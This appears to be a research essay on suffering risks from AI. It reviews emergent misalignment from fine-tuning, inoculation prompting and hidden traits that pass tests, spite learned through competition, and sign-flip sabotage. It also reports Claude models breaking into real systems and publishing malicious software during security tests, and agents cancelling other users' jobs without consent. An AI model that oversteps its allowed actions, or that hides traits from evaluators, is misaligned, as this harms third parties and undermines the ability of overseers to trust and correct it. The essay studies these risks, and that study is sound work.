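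Training on data with nothing harmful in it can still make a model misaligned. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained models on statements of unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original insecure-code study. Further comparisons showed that the unpopularity of the tastes was the cause. Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code study, describes another experiment in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. A model was trained on 90 innocuous facts that fitted Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite soup and composer, and it began to identify as him.

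These results matter for s-risks because the developers did not intend these models to be hostile, and someone checking the last two datasets for harmful content would probably have found none.

### Why a narrow flaw might spread

*A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) explains such results in terms of personas, which are bundles of traits that tend to occur together. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing. To do this well, it has to learn which traits go together, for example that a person who secretly sabotages a colleague's work is more likely to lie or to enjoy other people's misfortunes. Developers then train the model to behave as a helpful assistant, and this training mostly recombines characters the model can already imitate. If further training rewards one trait of a malicious character, the model may adopt the character's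 other traits too.

Researchers have found signs of this inside the models. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that then also appeared in response to questions unrelated to code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Training on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Adjusting single features raised the misalignment rate in normal models to as much as 62% and returned misaligned models almost to their original rate.

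A model could in principle learn to write bad code and change in no other way. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn such a narrow solution, but that the general solution, broad misalignment, is more stable and efficient. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment, which is a reason to be modest about predicting the effects of other training.

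The persona account leaves some results unexplained. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Perhaps the training data has to show the assistant itself behaving badly. The account may also fit future systems less well than present ones. Warncke and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI might have a character unlike any human's, or that strong optimisation might produce the same tendencies whatever persona the AI started with. In *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, CLR researchers list as an open question how much reinforcement learning weakens personas.

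### Inoculation prompting

If a model turns malicious because its training data implies a malicious character, developers may be able to prevent this by supplying another explanation for the data. In one method, inoculation prompting, they train the model with a short instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In a toy experiment from the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of research, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

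The instruction seems to work by making the trait less surprising. If the model has already been told to write in Spanish, training on Spanish answers does little to change its general habits. This could also explain why the model in the insecure-code experiment stayed normal when the user had asked for flawed code. CLR and its collaborators found that inoculation also reduces emergent misalignment.

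However, the trait may remain hidden. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculated models passed general tests but were still misaligned when a prompt resembled their training data. Later work at CLR found that prompts similar to the inoculation instruction can bring the trait back. CLR's researchers reduced this problem by training the model, without the instruction, on examples they were confident were safe. A hidden trait would be especially worrying if it appeared only in rare, important situations, such as a confrontation with another AI, because ordinary use would give no warning.

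### Newer models

Emergent misalignment varies a great deal between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

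A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always misbehaves. If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, for example, the shift is 0.5. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Model | Shift, all eight behaviours | Shift, anti-human sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.462 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.354 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.235 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.241 |
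| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.254 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.244 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The two newest models, at the bottom of the table, changed least. This is encouraging, but the training method adjusts only part of a model, and Qwen3.8 may have changed little because its unusual design left too much of it untouched. Ministral changed most, but it also lost some of its general ability, which may account for part of its high score. Model size made no clear difference.

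Insecure code, the dataset that started this research, produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions when Domingues and colleagues averaged over their models. It did have some effect, including a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, but far less than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where the rates of misaligned answers were 20% and 50%. Those two rates therefore can't be used as estimates for language models in general.

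In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that most combinations of model, dataset and type of failure cause no problem. They studied 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, and only about 22% of the combinations in the test set meaningfully increased the failure. They used multiple-choice questions, which may not predict how a model behaves in open conversation, and some of the datasets were deliberately harmless. Neither study fine-tuned the most capable commercial models of 2026, so it is unclear whether those are more or less susceptible.

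### Competition can reward harm

An AI could also learn to harm others because harm helped it succeed. Macé and colleagues are particularly concerned about training that selects agents for doing better than their rivals. Suppose an agent can give up c points to take h points from one of its n rivals. Its lead over the rivals' average then changes by

h/n − c.

An agent with a single rival increases its lead by 2 points if it gives up 1 point to make the rival lose 3. If training keeps whichever agent is ahead, it will favour the agent that does this. With 100 rivals, the same action reduces the agent's lead over the average rival by 0.97 points, so selection works against it unless the agent can harm many rivals at once. If training selects only on each agent's own score, an agent that harms others this way just loses a point. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest selecting agents on absolute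 performance and removing games in which one side can gain only what the other loses.

Biologists have studied the same problem in animals. Some have predicted that natural selection can favour indiscriminate spite in small populations, while others argue that selection favours spite only when it is aimed at less closely related individuals. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (Heydon, 2023) discusses a result by Forber and Smead in which larger benefits from helpful behaviour can give spiteful individuals an advantage over helpful ones. Developers who want to make AI systems kinder by increasing the reward for cooperation should therefore check that this works.

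Spite can also be useful as a commitment. Others are more likely to give in to an agent if they believe it will take revenge no matter how much it loses by doing so. Training may never correct an excessive desire for revenge. For example, AI systems might all cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If none of them betrays another during training, they never carry out this punishment, so training doesn't correct it even though it is far too harsh.

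AI systems could also learn revenge from people, since the wish to punish wrongdoers is far more common than a general wish to harm. Macé and colleagues add that people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. An AI that imitated human behaviour therefore seems more likely to become vengeful than hostile to everyone.

These arguments are theoretical, and they give more reason to expect harmful tactics than a wish to harm. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* illustrates the difference with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food if the partner had stolen from them, which looks like punishment. Capuchin monkeys did it whenever the partner had more food, regardless of how the partner got it, which looks like spite. During training, an AI that cared only about winning would hurt its rivals,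 as would one that had come to value the harm itself, but only the second would continue once this no longer helped it win.

### Hostile answers and stable goals

The fine-tuning results show that training can make a model say hostile things, but they give little information about whether it would choose to make someone suffer. In the insecure-code study, another language model scored how harmful each answer was. A call to enslave humanity and advice to hire a hitman both count as misaligned, although the first is about domination and the second about murder. The eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues measured include deception, discrimination and abusive language, but not sadism, spite or a desire for revenge.

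Steering experiments come a little closer to showing that AI systems could want to harm. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, strengthened features for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in Llama-3.3-70B. The model became far more exploitative, aggressive and callous in new scenarios, yet could still work out what other people were feeling, a combination also seen in people with these traits. But the researchers produced this character on purpose and left out sadism, the dark trait most relevant to s-risks. The model's callousness could also reflect indifference rather than a desire to harm.

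Taylor says a system has a goal if it chooses actions it believes will bring about some result, and does so in a wide range of situations, including ones unlike those in its training. The fine-tuned models don't meet that standard. They were inconsistent and sometimes behaved normally, and Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". According to *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, such models are typically less coherent than the models they were fine-tuned from. A system that wanted to hurt people one moment and help them the next would be dangerous, but poorly suited to a project lasting thousands of years.

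The hostility can also be easy to reverse. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, but 40 good examples greatly improved it, and it then seemed to resist the final stage. Both effects depended largely on the good answers being longer. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery mostly disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Because the model's character depended on the length of its training answers, it was not much like a settled desire.

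But future systems may be more consistent. Macé and colleagues describe how an early habit could become permanent. An AI might pick up various rough motives that help it do well in training, and some of these might later combine into a coherent goal. Once it understood its situation, it would have a reason to protect that goal from further training. If hurting rivals was among the early motives, the final goal might include it. They don't know whether AI systems will develop like this, or whether researchers could predict which motives would survive.

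Taylor's agenda describes more direct tests, in which Maxime Riché trains models to act spitefully in simple games and then checks whether they do so in other settings. If a model repeatedly accepted losses to hurt others in unfamiliar situations, with nothing to gain, that would be much stronger evidence of spite than a hostile answer to a question.

An AI that wants to harm affects the ranking only if it meets several conditions at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that a misaligned AI gains lasting control, a 1 in 100 chance that such an AI has a stable wish to harm, and a 1 in 10 chance that this is a wish for suffering rather than for death or domination. The combined probability is 1 in 10,000, so this AI would match conflict in the earlier example only if it caused the maximum possible suffering. If it caused a tenth of that, it would add as much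 as malevolent people did in that example. The fine-tuning experiments are a reason not to set the probability of a stable wish to harm extremely low, but they provide almost no evidence about whether that wish would be for suffering.

### Recklessness in real systems

Besides fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers give a model unusual training, there is evidence from models that nobody was trying to corrupt. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during security tests in which the models had to find secret information by hacking a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.

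Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete the task. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real in its written reasoning.

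The company then reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the target was real. At one point in the incident, these signs raised the proportion of runs in which Claude Mythos 5 said the target was real from about 11% to 88%, but it took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of runs either way. Evidence of a real victim should make a cruel agent more likely to take such actions and a considerate agent less likely. The lack of much change is what one would expect from indifference.

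After the model received a message stating plainly that the system was on the public internet, it never continued with its original method of attack, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. An agent that wanted to hurt people would have had no reason to stop. Anthropic also found no sign in any of the incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

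This is useful evidence about motive, but it comes from a few incidents that Anthropic investigated itself. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine them too. The task also gave the models no particular opportunity to make anyone suffer, so a sadistic tendency might not have shown. As far as the evidence goes, the models did harm because they put the task first, which fits incidental suffering better than malevolence.

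In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs based on what they wrote. Similarly, if a fine-tuned model writes that humans should be enslaved, that alone can't establish that it wants this.

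## How alignment and the spread of power change each pathway

If AI systems do harm mainly because they put the task first, as the Claude models in those incidents seem to have done, better alignment should make such harm rarer. But an AI that reliably does what its owner wants is more useful to a cruel owner. Spreading power also has mixed effects, because rivals can threaten each other but can also stop each other from doing terrible things.

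The table lists the main pathways that remain possible under six combinations of conditions. A "power" here is whoever makes the final decisions, which is the AI itself if alignment has failed and the people in charge of it if alignment has succeeded.

| | One dominant power | Several powers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment failed | Incidental suffering, because the AI doesn't care what its workers and simulations feel. Malevolence, if training gave it a wish to harm. | Incidental suffering and malevolence, for the same reasons. Conflict, if at least one AI cares about suffering and so gives the others something to threaten. |
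| Alignment nearly achieved | Near miss, with no rival to stop it. | Near miss, though rivals might contain it. Conflict, because an AI with roughly human values dislikes suffering enough for threats to work. |
| Alignment achieved | Malevolence, if a cruel person is in charge. Incidental suffering, if those in charge don't mind digital suffering. | Conflict, because some powers care about suffering and others may exploit this. Malevolence and incidental suffering, in the territory of any cruel or indifferent power. |

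No combination of alignment and power distribution rules out every pathway to astronomical suffering. If one power dominates, progress in alignment first replaces the risk of an indifferent AI with the risk of a near miss. With further progress, the outcome depends on what the people in charge want.

The table also assumes that every AI system turns out equally well aligned, and a mixture might be worse. Two indifferent systems have no reason to threaten each other with suffering, but an indifferent system facing a compassionate one does. Suppose two systems become dominant, and each independently has a probability a of caring about suffering. The chance that exactly one of them cares is

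2 × a × (1 − a),

which is 18% when a is 10%, 50% when a is 50%, and 18% again when a is 90%. On these assumptions, the danger from this kind of threat is greatest when alignment succeeds about half the time.

### Does alignment work reduce s-risks?

DiGiovanni sees a good case for alignment work because an AI beyond human control might run many suffering computations and might be especially willing to start conflicts that cause large-scale suffering. If developers prevented this loss of control, people would be better able to think about how to settle space without causing incidental suffering.

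He still concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. Most people's values may not protect digital minds, and an AI that shared those values might be especially inclined to spread sentient life without preventing serious suffering in it. Alignment could also give malevolent people control over a powerful technology. Finally, a little more alignment could turn distant failures into near misses. Complete alignment would remove only this last danger, because the other two come from what people would do with an AI that obeyed them.

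In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik uses made-up figures in arbitrary units to compare the suffering that a typical "rogue" AI and a human-inspired AI might cause.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | 10 | – |
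| Wild animals and simulations of nature | – | 3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | 100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | 15 |
| Unknown physics that allows far more computation | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | −50 |
| Total | 210 | 228.2 |

In this comparison, human empathy makes experiments less cruel, but human interests add new sources of suffering. The largest is simulations that people would run as ends in themselves, such as violent games with conscious monsters. An AI that makes paperclips, by contrast, would need little further computation once it had made them.

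The totals differ by less than a tenth, and Tomasik warns of "huge error bars", so they don't show that human control would be worse. Reducing the figure for valued simulations from 100 to 80 would reverse the order. The list also has no entry for conflict, and Tomasik discusses near misses separately.

Whether more alignment work helps depends partly on how much suffering to expect when alignment fails (F), nearly succeeds (N) and succeeds (A). Suppose the work prevents some failures, but a share s of these cases become near misses and the rest become successes. If near misses are worse than successes, the work reduces expected suffering when

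s < (F − A) / (N − A).

With invented suffering values of 20 for failure, 60 for a near miss and 8 for success, the limit is 12/52, or about 23%. If success involved at least as much suffering as failure, as in Tomasik's totals, no share of near misses would be small enough. Turning a near miss into a success would still reduce suffering, by 52 units with the invented values.

Successful alignment may lead to less suffering than failure, partly because most people, unlike an indifferent AI, would make small sacrifices to use painless designs. Failure may also be worse than indifference, since training can accidentally make a model hostile. Alignment work that prevents this would make both malevolence and conflict less likely.

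Alignment methods that keep an AI easy to correct or shut down could reduce near misses without bringing its goals any closer to human values. Tomasik thinks the risk of accidentally creating miserable minds may be highest when an AI's goals are close to human values but people have lost control of it. If they were still in control, they should notice the problem and fix it. Such methods would not help if the person in control were cruel, and might even make that person more secure in power.

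Developers can also consider how a design would fail. Tomasik would much rather lose control of an AI whose goal is to reduce something, such as cancer, than of one whose goal is always to increase something. DiGiovanni's conclusion is therefore convincing about alignment progress in general, but less so about work chosen to make failures safer.

### Sign flips and extortion

Giving an AI a full description of human values can lead to both near misses and conflict. Yudkowsky worried that such an AI would know exactly which outcomes people consider worst. An error could make the AI aim for those outcomes, and a rival could threaten to bring them about.

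Suppose an AI scores the present world at 0, human extinction at −100 and torment on a vast scale at −10,000. A rival demands resources and threatens to cause one of the two bad outcomes if refused. If the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the rival would carry out its threat, it would give up as much as 1 unit of value to avoid a threat of extinction, but as much as 100 to avoid a threat of torment. The rival can therefore gain far more by threatening torment. The same extreme score would also make torment the AI's most preferred outcome if the sign of the score were flipped.

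If an AI assigned −100 to extinction and to everything worse, as Yudkowsky proposed, a rival would gain no more by threatening torment than by threatening extinction. The same scoring would also protect against sign flips.

A sign flip could happen even if one AI controlled everything, because it requires only an error. Extortion requires a rival, and even an AI that works exactly as its designers intended could be a target. Spreading power among several actors might allow them to contain a flipped AI, but it would also create opportunities for extortion.

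Keeping any description of the worst outcomes out of the AI's goals protects less against extortion than against sign flips, because the AI's human overseers would still care about torment. A rival could threaten them directly and demand that they order the AI to give in. Yudkowsky's harmless decoy would divert threats as well as sign flips, much as a surrogate goal would, but only until the AI deleted it.

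### Malevolent control and double counting

Malevolence and conflict overlap even more. *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) lists the ways a malevolent person could give a powerful AI the goal of causing harm, punishment or destruction. They might run a company that builds its own AI, perhaps with stolen information, or they might gain control of the leading company's AI as an important employee, as a politician with power over the company, or by hacking into it.

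Such an AI could cause a catastrophe directly. It could also make conflict more likely if the malevolent person gave it a preference for conflict. Buhler suggests that the conditions for this could be basically the same as for the direct danger, except that the AI would prefer conflict instead of harm. Not every resulting catastrophe would be an s-risk, because killing everyone could satisfy some of these preferences.

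A shared starting point makes it easy to count the same danger twice. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance that a malevolent person gains control of a leading AI. If this happens, there is a 20% chance that the AI torments vast numbers of minds directly, and a 30% chance that it causes astronomical suffering through conflict. These chances include a 10% chance that it does both. The overall probabilities are then:

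- direct torment: 1% × 20% = 0.2%
- suffering through conflict: 1% × 30% = 0.3%
- at least one of the two: 1% × (20% + 30% − 10%) = 0.4%

Adding the first two figures would give 0.5%, which counts the cases with both kinds of suffering twice. Expected amounts of suffering can be added if we count each victim's suffering under only one heading. For example, suffering from a threat carried out by a cruel ruler's AI would count under conflict, and suffering the ruler inflicted for its own sake would count under malevolence.

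Even with careful counting, the two estimates would rise and fall together because both depend on the chance of malevolent control. If that chance were 2% instead of 1%, the risk of direct torment and this part of the risk from conflict would both double. The case for keeping malevolent people away from AI would be twice as strong, although the ranking of the two pathways might not change.

Buhler also describes a case that combines malevolence with a near miss. A person whose wishes are too mild to cause such a catastrophe might launch a "sign-flip attack", reversing the values of somebody else's AI. The result could be far worse than the attacker wanted. This would happen only if the original AI valued welfare and gave more weight to outcomes that affected more beings, so better alignment would make the attack more dangerous.

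The possibility of sabotage weakens one reason for giving sign flips an extremely low probability. The estimates from the online discussion were about bugs, and the usual precautions are designed to catch honest mistakes. Having two teams write an AI's goals separately wouldn't stop an insider who could change the finished system. Preventing sabotage would require security, which also reduces the other dangers from malevolent people.

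### One power or several

A single dominant power has no rivals to threaten it, so conflict would be much less likely. It might not stay unified, though. DiGiovanni points out that the distances between space settlements could make coordination between them very hard, and that hostile encounters with alien civilisations might also cause s-risks.

Dividing power makes some cruelty much more likely but cruelty everywhere much less likely. Suppose each power independently has a 5% chance of being cruel. If one power controls everything, there is a 5% chance that all resources are in cruel hands. If 20 powers each control a twentieth, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is cruel, but the expected share of resources in cruel hands is still 5%. A single power also has nobody to restrain it.

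The expected amount of cruelty then depends on how the powers affect each other. If the others stopped a cruel power half the time, the expected share would fall to 2.5%. If they couldn't reach it, for example because defence was much easier than attack, the share would stay at 5%. A cruel power might also use threats to take resources from the others, which would increase its share. The calculation also assumes that one dominant power is no more likely to be cruel than any other. That may be too optimistic if people with malevolent traits are more willing to seize total control.

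Indifference works similarly, except that a power that cares about digital minds can offer the others something in return for treating those minds better. If there is only one power and it is indifferent, nobody else has anything to offer it. But competition could also make the powers less willing to spend resources on painless designs, since any that did might fall behind.

Aligning AI systems wouldn't necessarily prevent conflict between several powers. Clifton and colleagues describe how AI systems that are trying to do what their overseers want could still fight each other when their overseers don't want them to. Developers might lock in designs that can't solve problems of information or commitment. The AI systems might unintentionally corrupt their overseers' preferences. Or a catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to correct an AI that had misunderstood them. But changes to early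 training might make an AI less spiteful or less fond of risk even if alignment fails.

There are also ways to reduce conflict without putting one power in charge. DiGiovanni suggests closer coordination between AI companies, since separately trained systems may have incompatible bargaining standards or be unable to understand each other well enough. He also suggests better security and stronger checks and balances inside the companies. Together, these measures would address conflict and malevolence, but they wouldn't make anyone care more about digital minds.

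### An experiment with separate agents

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of AI agents, in which each agent served a different person, with a single "coordinator" agent that served everyone. The agents in a team had different goals but shared a resource, such as a computing budget, that was too small to satisfy every request. The researchers used up to five leading models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, and usually ran each scenario 20 times with each arrangement.

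The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the settings, with teams whose agents could message each other. The figures for the computing budget and the software release are percentages of the best achievable value. The figures for the clinic show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot also got a new one.

| Setting | Model | Separate agents | One coordinator |
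|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| Shared computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| Software release | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the remaining setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

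Agents often failed because they did nothing or missed messages. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. In the personal assistant task, agents often placed the group's order before they had read a message about the request. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic agents clearer instructions, the success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than those for the coordinators without those instructions.

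Some of the behaviour looked more like conflict. In the computing task, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, so interference that harmed one user could still benefit the group.

This is good evidence that capable agents can serve a group badly even when useful compromises are available. It is very weak evidence about astronomical suffering, because the tasks didn't involve threats to cause suffering and the scores measured completed jobs, appointments and requests. The experiment also gives little support for putting one power in charge of the world, because the researchers had told the coordinator to serve every user, and a dictator's AI would have different instructions.
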